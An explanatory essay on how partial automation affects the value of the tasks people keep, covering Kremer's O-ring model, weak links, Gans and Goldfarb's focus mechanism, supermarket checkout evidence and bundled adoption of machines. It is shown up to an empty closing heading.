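# Partial automation under O-ring production and the value of the remaining human tasks

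## How tasks combine: separable work, O-ring production and weak links

A job is a set of tasks. A cook, for example, plans a menu, buys ingredients, cooks and plates the food. Automation moves a task from a person to a machine. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes this as capital replacing labour in a task that labour used to perform. In partial automation, machines take over some of a job's tasks and people keep the rest.

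The value of the remaining human tasks depends on how tasks combine into a finished product. In separable work, each task makes its own contribution, and the contributions add up. In O-ring production, task qualities multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. A weak link is a task whose shortfall caps total output no matter how well people or machines do the others. O-ring production and weak links differ in whether excellent work in one task can make up for poor work in another, though writers on AI and jobs often treat them as one idea.

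A firm will pay for a task up to what the task adds to the value of its output, which economists call the marginal product. If it offers much less, a rival can hire the worker away and still profit. A forecast of wages under partial automation therefore starts with whether having a machine do task A raises, lowers, or leaves unchanged what doing task B well adds to output.

### Separable work and exposure indices

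If a gardener looks after ten unrelated lawns and ruins one, a tenth of the output is lost and the other nine lawns keep their value. If a machine takes over nine of the lawns and mows them perfectly, the value of mowing the tenth well does not change. Total output is the sum of the output from each lawn, so we can work out the effect of automation one task at a time.

Most published measures of AI's reach into the labour market use this arithmetic. An exposure index scores an occupation by the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. The best-known one comes from a 2023 paper by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, *GPTs are GPTs*. It counts a task as directly exposed if access to a large language model would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) gives the usual scoring formula, which puts full weight on tasks the model can speed up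 alone and half weight on tasks that also need software built around the model. An occupation with ten tasks, three with full weight, four with half weight and three with none, would score (3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

That 0.5 is not the share of workers using AI or the share of working time that AI has automated, as *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* points out about its own scores. It also depends on the method. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) used seven open-weight models to rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. Compared with the benchmark index, its calibrated index counted fewer exposed workers under the benchmark's own weighting, but more when only direct exposure counted.

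The more serious problem is that exposure scores average over an occupation's tasks. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) warns that averaging may wrongly imply a linear production structure, in which two occupations with the same average face the same consequences. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) adds that which tasks a machine takes matters as much as how many, and an average does not show which ones. Eloundou and colleagues meant exposure as a measure of where AI could be involved in a job, as Alex Imas and a co-author stress in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026). A reader who takes "80% exposed" to mean "80% of the job gone" is assuming that the tasks are separable.

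### Kremer's production function

The main alternative takes its name from a rubber seal. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven, because cold weather had made one of its inexpensive O-rings fail. The economist Michael Kremer took the accident as the pattern for a whole class of work. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, considers a firm whose product requires n tasks, with one worker for each, and writes expected output as

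E(y) = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when every task goes perfectly. The important part is the product of the q's in the brackets. Each q is the quality of one task, meaning the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after the worker has done it. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who does the task perfectly 95 times in 100 and ruins the product the other five times, one who always takes 5 percent off the value, or one who does it perfectly half the time and takes off 10 percent the other half. Kremer assumes that workers make mistakes independently of each other and that a firm cannot replace quality with quantity, for example by hiring two mediocre chefs in place of one good one.

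Small flaws compound quickly when task qualities are multiplied. Ten tasks at 0.95 each yield 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60 of full value, while ten tasks at 0.99 yield about 0.90. If the qualities were averaged, as in an exposure index, the same improvement would raise the result only from 0.95 to 0.99.

When the quality of nine tasks is held fixed, the value of each unit of quality in the tenth is the product of the other nine qualities. If each of the nine has a quality of 0.95, a unit of quality in the tenth is worth 0.63 of the product's full value. If each has a quality of 0.99, it is worth 0.91. For a product worth $1 million when flawless, raising the tenth task from 0.95 to perfection would add about $31,500 in the first case and $45,700 in the second. The same improvement by the tenth worker is worth 45 percent more because the other nine tasks are done better. Economists say that output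 has a positive cross-derivative in the qualities of any two tasks, meaning that raising the quality of one increases the marginal product of the other.

Conversely, lower quality in some tasks reduces the return on quality in the others. In Kremer's example, everyone in an economy becomes half as good at two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting. Output falls by 75 percent, and so does the return on quality in every other task, so the people doing those tasks have less reason to train.

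Kremer uses the cross-derivative to show that competition matches skilled workers with skilled colleagues. Suppose there are two firms with two tasks each, and four workers, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. Pairing like with like produces 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units of output, while mixed pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. A firm that already has one 0.9 worker gains 0.36 by hiring a second instead of a 0.5 worker. A firm with a 0.5 worker gains only 0.20 from the same hire, so the first firm bids more for the 0.9 worker.

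Pay then rises steeply with skill. Without capital, a firm whose n workers all have skill q pays each of them Bqⁿ. In ten-task firms, a worker with skill 0.99 is about 4 percent better than one with skill 0.95 but earns 51 percent more. With capital in the formula and α equal to one third, the gap widens to 86 percent, because firms give more equipment to workers who rarely waste it.

Kremer's evidence for O-ring production is indirect. Secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, rich countries specialise in complicated products, and firms interview many people for one job instead of hiring anyone who applies at a wage that matches their skill. Kremer concedes that each fact may have other causes. In *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages*, a podcast episode on the paper, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2026) suggest that rich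 partners may pay their secretaries more because they would feel bad about paying them a low wage. They find the O-ring idea most convincing for the abilities of a single worker, fairly convincing for firms, and weak as the main explanation of why some countries are rich.

That ranking suits the study of partial automation, which is mostly about tasks inside one job. It changes what carries over from Kremer, though, because his tasks belong to different people who can move between firms. When one person does all ten tasks, there are no workers to match, but the cross-derivative is still positive. The number of tasks is also partly a convention. Kremer notes that a waiter's work can be treated as one task with a q of 0.97 or as three tasks (taking the order, serving and collecting the bill) with a q of about 0.99 each, and the product is the same.

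### Weak links and the ceiling on quality

"Complement" has two meanings in this literature. In the looser sense, which covers O-ring production, two tasks are complements if doing one better makes the other more valuable, so the cross-derivative is positive. The stricter sense depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, more of one task makes up poorly for less of another, and the tasks are weak links. O-ring tasks don't meet this stricter condition.

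Jones (2010), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, combines inputs with a generalised average whose one adjustable parameter sets σ. As σ falls, the formula changes from the arithmetic mean, which is separable work, to the geometric mean at σ = 1, the harmonic mean at σ = 0.5, and finally the minimum, where output equals the worst input. The table applies these four rules to a job with two equally important tasks, one of them stuck at 0.25 while the other improves.

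| Rule | σ | Other task at 1 | Other task at 4 | Other task without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | infinite | 0.63 | 2.13 | no limit |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | no limit |
| Harmonic mean | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Only the last two rows describe weak links, where the weak task caps output however good the strong task gets. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) bases its forecast of economic growth on this property. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though someone must still decide which matrix to invert.

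A product of qualities belongs in the second row. The product of two qualities is the square of their geometric mean, so tasks substitute for each other just as they do in the geometric mean, and σ is one. If one task's quality drops from 1 to 0.5, raising another's from 1 to 2 restores the full value. Kremer's formula rules this out because q is defined as a share of maximum value, which cannot exceed one, rather than because the formula multiplies qualities. Later in the same paper, Kremer lets q exceed one for mathematical convenience, and this offsetting becomes possible.

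Jones nonetheless reads Kremer as the extreme case in which all inputs combine in fixed proportions, and Jones and Tonetti also credit their weak links to Kremer. The reading is partly right, because quantities do combine in fixed proportions. Every shuttle needs every part, and a second set of O-rings does not replace a missing fuel tank. But the qualities of the parts multiply, which matters here because automation often changes quality.

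When task quality is capped at one, O-ring production resembles a weak link in that the product of the qualities can never exceed the lowest of them. But ten tasks at 0.95 produce an output of 0.60 under multiplication, compared with 0.95 under the minimum rule. Improving any task raises output under multiplication, whereas under the minimum rule improving a task that is not the worst has no effect. With nine tasks at 0.99 and one at 0.50, multiplication means that extra quality raises output by 0.91 per unit in the poor task and still by 0.46 per unit in any of the good ones.

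So for any real job there are two things to find out. Do the tasks multiply, and does quality have a ceiling?

### A cook, a chip factory, a basketball team and a backup

Imas and the co-author use the cook as a plain example of O-ring work, because nobody wants a cook who follows only most of the steps of a recipe. That seems right for a single dish, since spoiled fish ruins the plate however good the sauce is. But cooking has no obvious maximum quality, and a restaurant with one extraordinary dish can get away with dull desserts and hard chairs. Above some basic standard of safety and competence, a cook's work looks more like a product of task qualities that have no upper limit, so excellence in one task can make up for weakness in another.

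The chip factory fits Kremer's formula much better, including its ceiling on the quality of each step. Benzell describes a plant where a thousand steps must all go exactly right. If each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, 90 percent of the output survives. At 99.9 percent per step, 37 percent survives, and at 99 percent, about one unit in 23,000. No step can do better than succeed every time, so extra precision in one cannot make up for errors in another. A manager who applied the minimum rule and looked only at the worst step would see 99.9 percent and miss that most of the output is lost.

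If basketball players' skills multiplied, Kremer's matching result implies that the stars would play together. Benzell at first thinks they do, since other good players wanted to follow LeBron James when he went to Miami. Fradkin answers that the league's superstars mostly play on different teams. One reason may be that there is only one ball, so stars take shots from each other and a second great scorer adds less than the first. Benzell allows that stars may get in each other's way. The league's salary cap and draft also spread talent, so the dispersal of stars does not settle which formula fits. The example does show that whether one person's good work makes another's worth more is a better test for O-ring production than whether everyone has to play well.

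When one party backs up another, better work by one makes the other's worth less, the reverse of the O-ring case. Kremer mentions a critical task like flying an aeroplane, with a second pilot in case the first fails. Similarly, a factory might have two suppliers for a part it needs from only one of them. If each delivers on time with probability 0.9, independently, the part arrives with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99. The backup matters only when the main supplier fails, so making the backup one percentage point more reliable raises the chance of delivery by 0.1 points. If the main supplier improves to 0.99, that gain falls to 0.01 points. It is therefore best to pair strong suppliers with weak ones. Two factories that share out two suppliers at 0.99 and two at 0.8 can expect about 0.04 failures between them if they pair like with like, and 0.004 if each takes one of either kind.

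Backups matter beyond suppliers, because a person who checks a machine's output, or steps in when it stops, is often a backup. Having several ways to reach the same goal has a similar effect. Benzell gives the example of spaceflight. If there are two or three different ways of reaching orbit, each with its own weak link, none of those links matters as much as the O-ring once did.

### Automation and the value of the human links

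Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, turned Kremer's formula into a general account of automation to explain why two centuries of labour-saving machines had not abolished work. A central claim is that "tasks that cannot be substituted by automation are generally complemented by it". Most work needs several essential inputs, and improving one does not remove the need for the others. The reliability of any one link in a chain matters little when the other links often fail, and a great deal when they are reliable. Autor concludes that when a machine makes some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster, the remaining human links gain value.

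In Kremer's ten-task example, making nine tasks more reliable raises the value of quality in the tenth from 0.63 to 0.91 per unit of product. Making them cheaper or faster does not by itself raise that value. If a machine does the nine tasks at half the cost and at the old quality of 0.95, the value of quality in the tenth stays at 0.63. Any gain has to come by another route, such as a lower price that brings in more customers, or freed hours that the worker can spend on the tenth task. Gans and Goldfarb (2026) build their model in *O-Ring Automation* on the freed hours. A firm may well accept a machine that is cheap and somewhat worse. If quality in the nine tasks falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the value of quality in the human task drops from 0.63 to 0.39.

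Autor does not treat the gain as automatic either, and names three factors that decide who gets it. The first is whether workers can supply the tasks that the machine complements. A construction worker who is expert with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally see wages fall. The second is the supply of labour, since pay is held down if many other people can take up the complementary task. In one extreme case that Autor cites, new estate agents entered the trade as house prices rose and wiped out the whole average wage gain. The third is how demand responds to better technology. As farming became much more productive, households spent a smaller share of their income on food, whereas better medical technology has accompanied a growing share spent on health.

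Autor and Neil Thompson, also at MIT, later refined the first of these conditions. In a 2024 lecture summarised by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they argued that the effect on the remaining human tasks depends on which tasks the machine takes and how removing them changes the expertise the rest of the job requires. The same task can be among the more expert parts of one occupation and the less expert parts of another.

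## Why automating some tasks can improve the rest: the focus mechanism

When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend the time saved on the remaining tasks and may do them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives examples from office and hospital work. A manager who spends less time on scheduling can give more attention to a difficult negotiation, and a lawyer who no longer reviews documents can take more care over strategy.

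In O-ring production, each of these improvements multiplies the value of the whole product. A firm can therefore gain from a machine that does its task considerably worse than the worker did. We can use the model in *O-Ring Automation* to calculate how much worse the machine can be.

### The model

A job has n tasks, and the worker has h hours to divide among them. When the worker does a task by hand, its quality is a times the hours spent on it, where a is the worker's productivity. Gans and Goldfarb assume a is the same for every task. The firm can instead rent a machine for any task at a cost of r. The machine does the task at a fixed quality, θ, and takes none of the worker's time. Output is the product of all n qualities.

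Before automation, the worker does best to split the hours evenly. With eight hours and two tasks, four hours on each gives 4 × 4 = 16, five and three gives 15, and six and two gives 12. Each of the n tasks therefore gets h/n hours and reaches a quality of ah/n, so output (with ^ marking a power) is

(ah/n)^n

If machines take over k tasks, the worker has h/(n − k) hours for each of the other n − k tasks, and output becomes

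θ^k × (ah/(n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose a job has ten tasks, the worker has ten hours, and a = 1. Each task gets one hour and has a quality of 1, so output is also 1. If a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend about an hour and seven minutes on each of the other nine. Their quality rises to about 1.11 each, and their product is about 2.58, so output becomes 2.58 × θ, where θ is the machine's quality. Output rises to 2.58 if the machine matches the worker's old quality (θ = 1), and falls below its old level only if θ is less than about 0.39.

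For any number of tasks, we find the break-even quality by setting the two formulas equal and solving for θ. Automating k tasks raises output if θ is greater than

(ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The first part, ah/n, is the quality that the worker reached on each task before automation. The second part is a fraction below one that measures how much worse than the worker the machines can be. It is 0.39 in the ten-task job with one task automated, 0.50 with five and 0.77 with nine. The number of tasks in the job matters less. With one task automated, the fraction is 0.50 in a two-task job and falls towards 0.37 as the number of tasks grows.

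In May 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly raised the nine-task case when he said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans reads the remark as describing the focus mechanism. In the model, the worker spends ten times as many hours on the last task as before, which raises output as long as the machines reach 77 percent of the worker's old quality on the other nine.

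### The bar for the next task

The break-even fractions come from comparing a set of machines with no machines. A firm that has already automated some tasks must instead decide whether to automate one more.

Suppose the worker still does m tasks, each at a quality of ah/m. These tasks contribute (ah/m)^m to the product. If a machine takes one of them, the contribution becomes θ × (ah/(m − 1))^(m − 1). The tasks that machines already do stay as they were, so output rises only if θ is greater than

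(ah/m) × ((m − 1)/m)^(m − 1)

The first part is the quality the worker now reaches, which rises as m falls because the worker has more time for each remaining task. The second part is the allowance for focus, which is 0.39 with ten tasks left, 0.41 with five and 0.50 with two. With one task left it is 1, because the worker has no other task to spend the freed time on. Most of the increase in the bar the machine must meet comes from the first part.

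The table gives both figures for the ten-task job, as multiples of the worker's original quality.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Break-even quality for all the machines together | Bar for the last task added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.43 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 2.50 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 3.33 | 0.60 | 1.05 |
| 9 | 10.00 | 0.77 | 2.50 |
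| 10 | none | 1.00 | 10.00 |

If θ is 0.8, automating nine tasks raises output from 1 to 1.34, but automating five raises it to 10.5, which is the maximum. Automating a sixth would raise output further only if θ were above 0.82. Even if the machine is exactly as good as the worker originally was at everything, the firm should leave four tasks to the worker, who can do them better than the machine by spending two and a half hours on each. Gans and Goldfarb call task-by-task comparisons of people and machines incomplete because automating one task changes the return to automating the others.

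These comparisons leave out the rent r on each machine. The extra output must also cover that rent, so the threshold for profitable automation is higher.

The break-even figures are more reliable than the size of the gains, which is not a forecast. In this model, doubling the working day in a ten-task job would multiply output by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which would not happen in any real job. The break-even figures depend only on which of two products of task qualities is larger. If customers valued the output at the tenth root of the product of qualities, automating one task at the worker's old quality would raise value by 10 percent instead of 158 percent, but the break-even quality would still be 0.39.

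The mechanism works in a real job only if the worker puts the freed time into the remaining tasks and does them better with the extra time. The worker must also be good enough at those tasks for the time to be worth much, and must not get worse at them by giving up the automated task. People have disputed each of these premises.

### Where the freed time goes

In Benzell and Fradkin's discussion of the model, Benzell objects that the worker might take the freed time as leisure. If the worker in the ten-task job still spends one hour on each of the nine remaining tasks, the quality of those tasks stays at 1, and the machine's quality must also be 1 to keep output unchanged. If the worker puts half of the freed hour into those tasks, the break-even machine quality is 0.61. The same figure applies if the worker spends the other half hour writing instructions for the machine and checking its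 work, tasks that the model leaves out.

Some evidence suggests that workers spend some of the time they save on leisure. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8 percent. But the correlation between time saved and change in output was practically zero (0.008), and the share of time at work that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh suggest that salaried workers with fixed quotas have little reason to produce more.

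The survey is weaker evidence on quality. It asked people to rate their volume of output, with 100 as the level before they used AI. A lawyer who wrote the same number of briefs with more care would have answered 100. The time savings were also small, and about half of the users reported hardly any change.

Fradkin replies to Benzell that O-ring production itself gives people a reason to reinvest the time. A podcaster whose audience grows from thousands to millions, partly because software now does the editing, gains far more from each further improvement. Benzell answers that people also work less as they get richer. Which effect is larger will depend on how the worker is paid. A self-employed podcaster keeps the gain from a better episode, whereas a clerk on a fixed salary may gain only the free half hour.

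The worker can also use freed time to make more units. Suppose the worker in the ten-task job still spends an hour on each manual task and uses the spare time to start another unit. With one task automated, that yields 11 percent more units, so the machine breaks even at 0.90 of the worker's old quality, instead of 0.39 under focus. The break-even quality is 0.87 with five tasks automated and 0.77 with nine. The figure for nine is the same as under focus because, in the model, spending ten times as long on the one remaining task is worth the same as doing it ten times. A firm whose customers pay for quantity therefore needs a much better first machine than the focus formula implies.

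The employer may also decide how to use the time saved. Gans points out that firms can redraw jobs after automation. If AI begins to read medical images, a hospital might have the radiologist monitor the AI model while she continues consulting with other doctors, or it might give the monitoring to a specialist. In the ten-task job, if the employer automates five tasks and adds five from somebody else's job, the worker is back to one hour per task. The employer may save a salary, but the remaining tasks get no better.

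### Whether more time means better work

Gans and Goldfarb assume that quality rises in proportion to hours, so a second hour on a task adds as much quality as the first. Most work is probably not like that. If quality rises with the square root of the time spent, each break-even fraction becomes the square root of its previous value. For the ten-task job, the fraction becomes 0.62 with one task automated, 0.71 with five and 0.88 with nine. If extra time adds nothing, the fraction is 1 and the focus mechanism disappears.

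Quality may also have a ceiling, as it does in Kremer's original formula. Suppose the worker does all ten tasks at 0.95 and would do them perfectly with a little more time. Automating one task can then raise the other nine to 1 at most, and the machine breaks even at 63 percent of the worker's old quality. If the worker starts at 0.99, the machine has to reach 91 percent. So a firm can most easily use a bad machine where people's work suffers from a lack of time, and it needs a nearly perfect one where they already do the job nearly perfectly.

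Gong and Png (2022), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, reach a similar result through effort instead of hours. They assume that working harder at one task makes it harder to put effort into another, either because switching between tasks is tiring or because both draw on the same limited attention. Automating one task then makes it easier to work hard at the other. Automation can be profitable even when the machine does its task no more cheaply than the worker did, as long as the fixed cost of installing it is small.

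Gong and Png tested this in four Singapore supermarkets that had two kinds of checkout. Cashiers scanned and packed the shopping at both, but they took payment only at conventional counters. At scan-only counters, customers paid at a machine. Over 38 days in 2017 and 2018, store managers rotated cashiers between counters daily. The analysis covers 38 cashiers and more than 152,000 transactions. After allowing for differences between cashiers and between times of the week, Gong and Png found that cashiers scanned 10.9 percent faster when they did not have to take payment, and that slower cashiers gained more.

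The average basket took 0.532 minutes to scan and pack at a conventional counter, and payment took another 0.126. By Gong and Png's calculation, a cashier at a scan-only counter could serve 2.11 customers a minute instead of 1.52. Of the extra 0.59, 0.36 came from no longer taking payment and 0.23 from scanning faster. An estimate that treated the tasks as separable would have left out the gain from faster scanning.

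Gong and Png's study is the closest thing to a direct test of the focus mechanism, and it broadly supports the claim that relieving people of one task can improve how they do another. The result differs from Gans and Goldfarb's model, though, because cashiers spent less time on each basket rather than more, and the improvement was in speed, not quality. The likely cause is that cashiers no longer had to divide their attention. At conventional counters, those who scanned 1 percent faster took about 0.66 percent longer over payment, which suggests that the two tasks competed for the same effort. Gong and Png acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the machine from the effect of specialising, since no store had one person scanning and another taking payment.

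### Skills that do not move with the hours

Benzell raises another objection with an example from basketball, which rewards both height and agility. If the rules changed so that height no longer mattered, a tall player could not convert the spare height into agility. Fradkin calls this a straw man, and it does misread the model, because Gans and Goldfarb assume that workers move hours between tasks, not talents. But the objection does show that the model assumes a is the same for every task.

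Suppose two lawyers each have two hours and two tasks, drafting and advising clients. One has a productivity of 3 at drafting and 1 at advising, and the other has the reverse. With an hour on each task, both produce 3 × 1 = 3. If a machine drafts at a quality of 1, both can spend two hours advising. The lawyer who was good at drafting then produces 1 × 2 = 2, a third less than before, and the lawyer who was good at advising produces 1 × 6 = 6, twice as much as before. Their employer could not have told them apart by their old output, but with the machine one produces three times as much as the other.

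For each lawyer in a two-task job, the machine still breaks even at half the worker's old quality at the automated task, which is 1.5 for the good drafter and 0.5 for the good adviser. The same machine can therefore help the adviser but not the drafter. Freund and Mann, in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, build a model of the whole labour market on this idea. When a machine takes over one task in their model, the remaining tasks matter more, so the effect on a worker's wage depends on all of their skills.

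### What the automated task was teaching

Doing one task can also make a person better at another. Fradkin's example is correcting a podcast transcript, which is hard to do well without having taken part in the conversation. A researcher who reads every source for a summary may ask better questions in the next interview. If a machine takes over such a task, the worker has more time for the others but may do them worse.

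A small loss of productivity at the remaining tasks can cancel the gain from focus. In the ten-task job, automating one task gives the worker 11 percent more time for each of the other nine. If giving up the task makes the worker 5 percent less productive at each of the nine, the break-even quality of the machine rises from 0.39 to 0.61. If it makes the worker 10 percent less productive, the machine has to be as good as the worker was at the automated task.

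Trammell (2026), in *Workflows and Automation*, suggests that these learning spillovers may be why employers hire people for whole jobs instead of buying labour one task at a time. He uses the term "workflow" for a cluster of tasks in which practising one makes a worker much better at the others. When machines can do only the first few tasks in a workflow, workers keep doing some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the rest, so output rises little or not at all. Automating the remaining tasks raises output more, because nobody then needs the practice and it becomes efficient to use the machines fully.

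Trammell's argument weakens the case for the first machine in particular. If focus were all that mattered, a firm could use its worst machine for the first task, where the required quality is lowest. If doing one task also helps a worker learn the others, the first machine may free almost no time. How much the tasks help in this way probably varies a lot within a single job. A project manager learns very little about running the project from approving time sheets, but may learn a great deal from sitting in on client calls.

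The loss of learning can also build up over a career. *Automation, Learning and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi et al., 2026) models an economy in which workers gain skill from the tasks they perform and later become managers. When workers learn a lot from their jobs, cheaper automation raises welfare through that learning. But the same economy can also settle into a state in which people learn little, and cheaper automation then pushes it into a "human-capital trap". In the focus formula, *a* would then depend on which tasks earlier workers had a chance to practise.

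Data from one task can also help to automate others, as Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study in *Data-Driven Automation*. When tasks are complements, sharing data across a wider range of tasks barely changes the pace of automation in their simulations, because the economy already spreads its data evenly. Making each task benefit more from the others' data gives automation a one-time boost.

### Tasks that people enjoy

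The model also assumes that hours go to the tasks where they add most to output. But workers have their own preferences, and Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, asks what changes in an O-ring job if they enjoy some tasks enough to do them unpaid.

Gans compares two ways of paying by the hour. The firm can set a price for the whole bundle of tasks, or it can pay for a minimum amount of time on each task and leave workers free to add more. If both contracts can produce the same division of time, the wage bill is identical, even though the firm gets some unpaid hours under the second. This is probably because people judge a job as a whole, so an employer who relies on unpaid hours has to offer more for the paid ones.

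A paid minimum cannot stop a worker from spending too long on a favourite task. Suppose the worker in the ten-task job gives two hours to a favourite and splits the other eight evenly among the remaining nine tasks. The favourite now has a quality of 2, but output falls to 69% of what an even split would produce. If a machine takes over the favourite, the worker's ten hours all go to the other nine tasks, and a machine quality of 0.27 is enough to match the earlier output. If the worker had been splitting time evenly across all ten tasks, the machine would need a quality of 0.39. Gans calls this a containment motive for automation, because the firm automates the task to keep the worker from spending too long on it, even though the worker may be very good at it. A salaried contract that can price the whole bundle in enough detail removes the distortion that comes with hourly pay.

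Workers may also put freed time into the tasks they prefer. If a machine takes over one of the ten tasks and the worker spends the whole freed hour on a single favourite among the rest, that task doubles in quality and the other eight stay the same. If the machine does its task as well as the worker did, output doubles, whereas splitting the hour evenly would have multiplied it by 2.58.

Payroll records may not show these changes. Gans describes a software engineer who uses AI to spend less time on documentation, support tickets and routine debugging, then spends the time saved refining a tool because they enjoy it. The engineer's pay and paid hours may stay almost the same even though the job has changed. Two jobs with the same automated tasks, AI and payroll can differ in how long people actually work and what they do. A study that relied on wages and paid hours could therefore overlook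 both better work and a longer working day. Deadlines or the hope of promotion, as well as enjoyment, can lead people to work the extra hours.

Evidence suggests that workers care a good deal about which tasks are automated. *Automation Enables Specialization* describes taking payment, especially in cash, as stressful. *Redesigning Jobs by Automating Disfavored Tasks Benefits Workers* estimates that cashiers at a supermarket chain would give up between 1.5 and 7.3 percent of their wages to scan items without taking payment, and finds that their heart rate was 3.5 percent lower when they worked this way. Suh and Oh found that after people took up generative AI, the share of working time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others.

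Gans argues that to find out whether the remaining tasks improve, researchers need records of how long people spend on each task before and after automation, and measures of how well they do the tasks they keep.

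## Which tasks a firm automates, and why several go at once

The focus formulas give the machine quality above which automation raises output, ignoring rent. When task qualities multiply and rent is included, a firm that decides whether to automate each task separately, by comparing the machine with the worker, can reject machines that would have been profitable.

### Machines that pay only together

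Suppose a job has three tasks, and a worker with three hours spends one hour on each, at a quality of 1. A machine can do any one of the tasks at a quality of 1.5, for a rent of 2.8 units of output. If the firm rents one machine, the worker has an hour and a half for each of the other two tasks, and output is 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375. If it rents two, the worker has three hours for the last task, and output is 1.5 × 1.5 × 3 = 6.75.

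| Tasks automated | Output | Total rent | Output minus rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.375 | 2.8 | 0.575 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 5.6 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 3.375 | 8.4 | −5.025 |

One machine adds 2.375 to output and costs 2.8, so it loses money, but two machines together add 5.75 and cost 5.6, so they make a profit. The second machine adds more than the first (3.375 against 2.375) because it multiplies a product that the first has already made bigger. A manager who tried one machine and saw it lose money would have no reason to try a second.

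If the rent stays at 2.8 while machine quality slowly improves from 1, the firm rents nothing until quality reaches about 1.48. It then rents two machines at once, and output jumps from 1 to about 6.6. Renting just one is never the best choice. A falling rent has the same effect. With machine quality at 1.5, the firm rents nothing at a rent of 2.90 and two machines at 2.87. Gans and Goldfarb call this bundled adoption, and they stress that it can happen even when the technology improves smoothly. Machine quality could therefore rise steadily for years with no adoption, until a very small improvement led to a great deal of it.

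This result depends more on how customers value quality than the break-even qualities do. If customers valued the output at the cube root of the product of qualities, the first machine would add 0.50 and the second only 0.39. Any rent low enough for the second machine would then be low enough for the first one alone, and a firm could safely add machines one at a time. So the focus model predicts bundled adoption only where customers pay steeply more for better work. They may do so for a film or a legal defence in a murder trial, but are less likely to for invoices.

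Trammell's learning spillovers give firms another reason to automate several tasks together. In his example, from Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), a programmer spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If a language model writes the code, but the programmer takes twice as long to debug code that somebody else wrote, debugging fills the whole day and the model saves no time. A machine that could also debug would free the entire day. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) instead attributes the automation of several tasks at once to the order of the steps in a workflow.

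Workers' preferences can also make the cost of one task depend on how much of another is automated. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) models a firm that has two kinds of task and cannot see which kind each worker finds more tiresome. The firm lets workers choose from a menu of assignments, designed both to get the work done and to give workers a reason to reveal their preferences. If the firm knows those preferences fairly well, automating some of one task makes the other cheaper to staff. If it knows little about them, automation can make the other task more expensive, a loss that would not appear in a comparison of machine and worker at the automated task.

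### Automating part of a task

In the focus model, a machine does either all of a task or none of it. "Partial automation" can also mean that AI does part of a single task and a person does the rest. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) that this is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

They argue that a firm will keep buying accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves. A more accurate model leaves less for a person to sort out, but each addition of data, computing power or model size helps less than the last. Good accuracy can therefore be fairly cheap while near-perfect accuracy costs many times more.

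Suppose a firm spends 100 a year on wages for a task. A system that does half of the task costs 10 a year, and each further halving of the human share doubles the cost of the system. Automating half the task saves 50 for 10, a net gain of 40. Automating three quarters saves 75 for 20, a net gain of 55. Automating seven eighths saves 87.5 for 40, a net gain of only 47.5, so the firm should stop at three quarters. But if a hundred such firms share one system, the cost to each is much smaller, and they minimize their total costs by automating until people do only about 3 percent of the task.

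Li and colleagues estimated a model of this kind for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They identified 420 tasks in 263 occupations that computer vision could help with, surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about how accurate each task has to be, and estimated the cost of accuracy from experiments in which they trained models further. They found that when each firm builds its own system, automation is cost-effective for work that accounts for about 11 percent of the wages paid for these tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. When a provider spreads the development cost over every firm with the same task, the share rises sharply, and firms that adopt a system typically automate the large majority of the task.

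The shared-cost result weakens the claim that people will keep a lasting part in most tasks. Firms increasingly start from a general model that someone else paid to develop, so the shared-cost case is the more relevant one. And if people keep 3 percent of a task, one person can cover what remains of about thirty such tasks. Li and colleagues also consider each task separately, with its required accuracy set in advance. In O-ring production, though, a firm that improves the rest of a job has a reason to buy more accuracy in that task too.

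### The last task and the whole wage

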